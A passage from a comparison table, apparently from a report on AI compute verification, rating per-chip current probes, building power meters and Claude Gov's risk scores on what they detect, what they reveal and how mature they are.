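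| Current probe on each chip | No | No | Detects training on that chip | Training or inference only | Possibly weights and users' text | Tests on one accelerator |
| Power meter for the building | No | No | Misses fine-tuning | Large training runs only | Pattern of activity | Simulations |
| Claude Gov's risk scores | No | No | No | Partly | How often prompts look risky | In use, but not designed for inspection |
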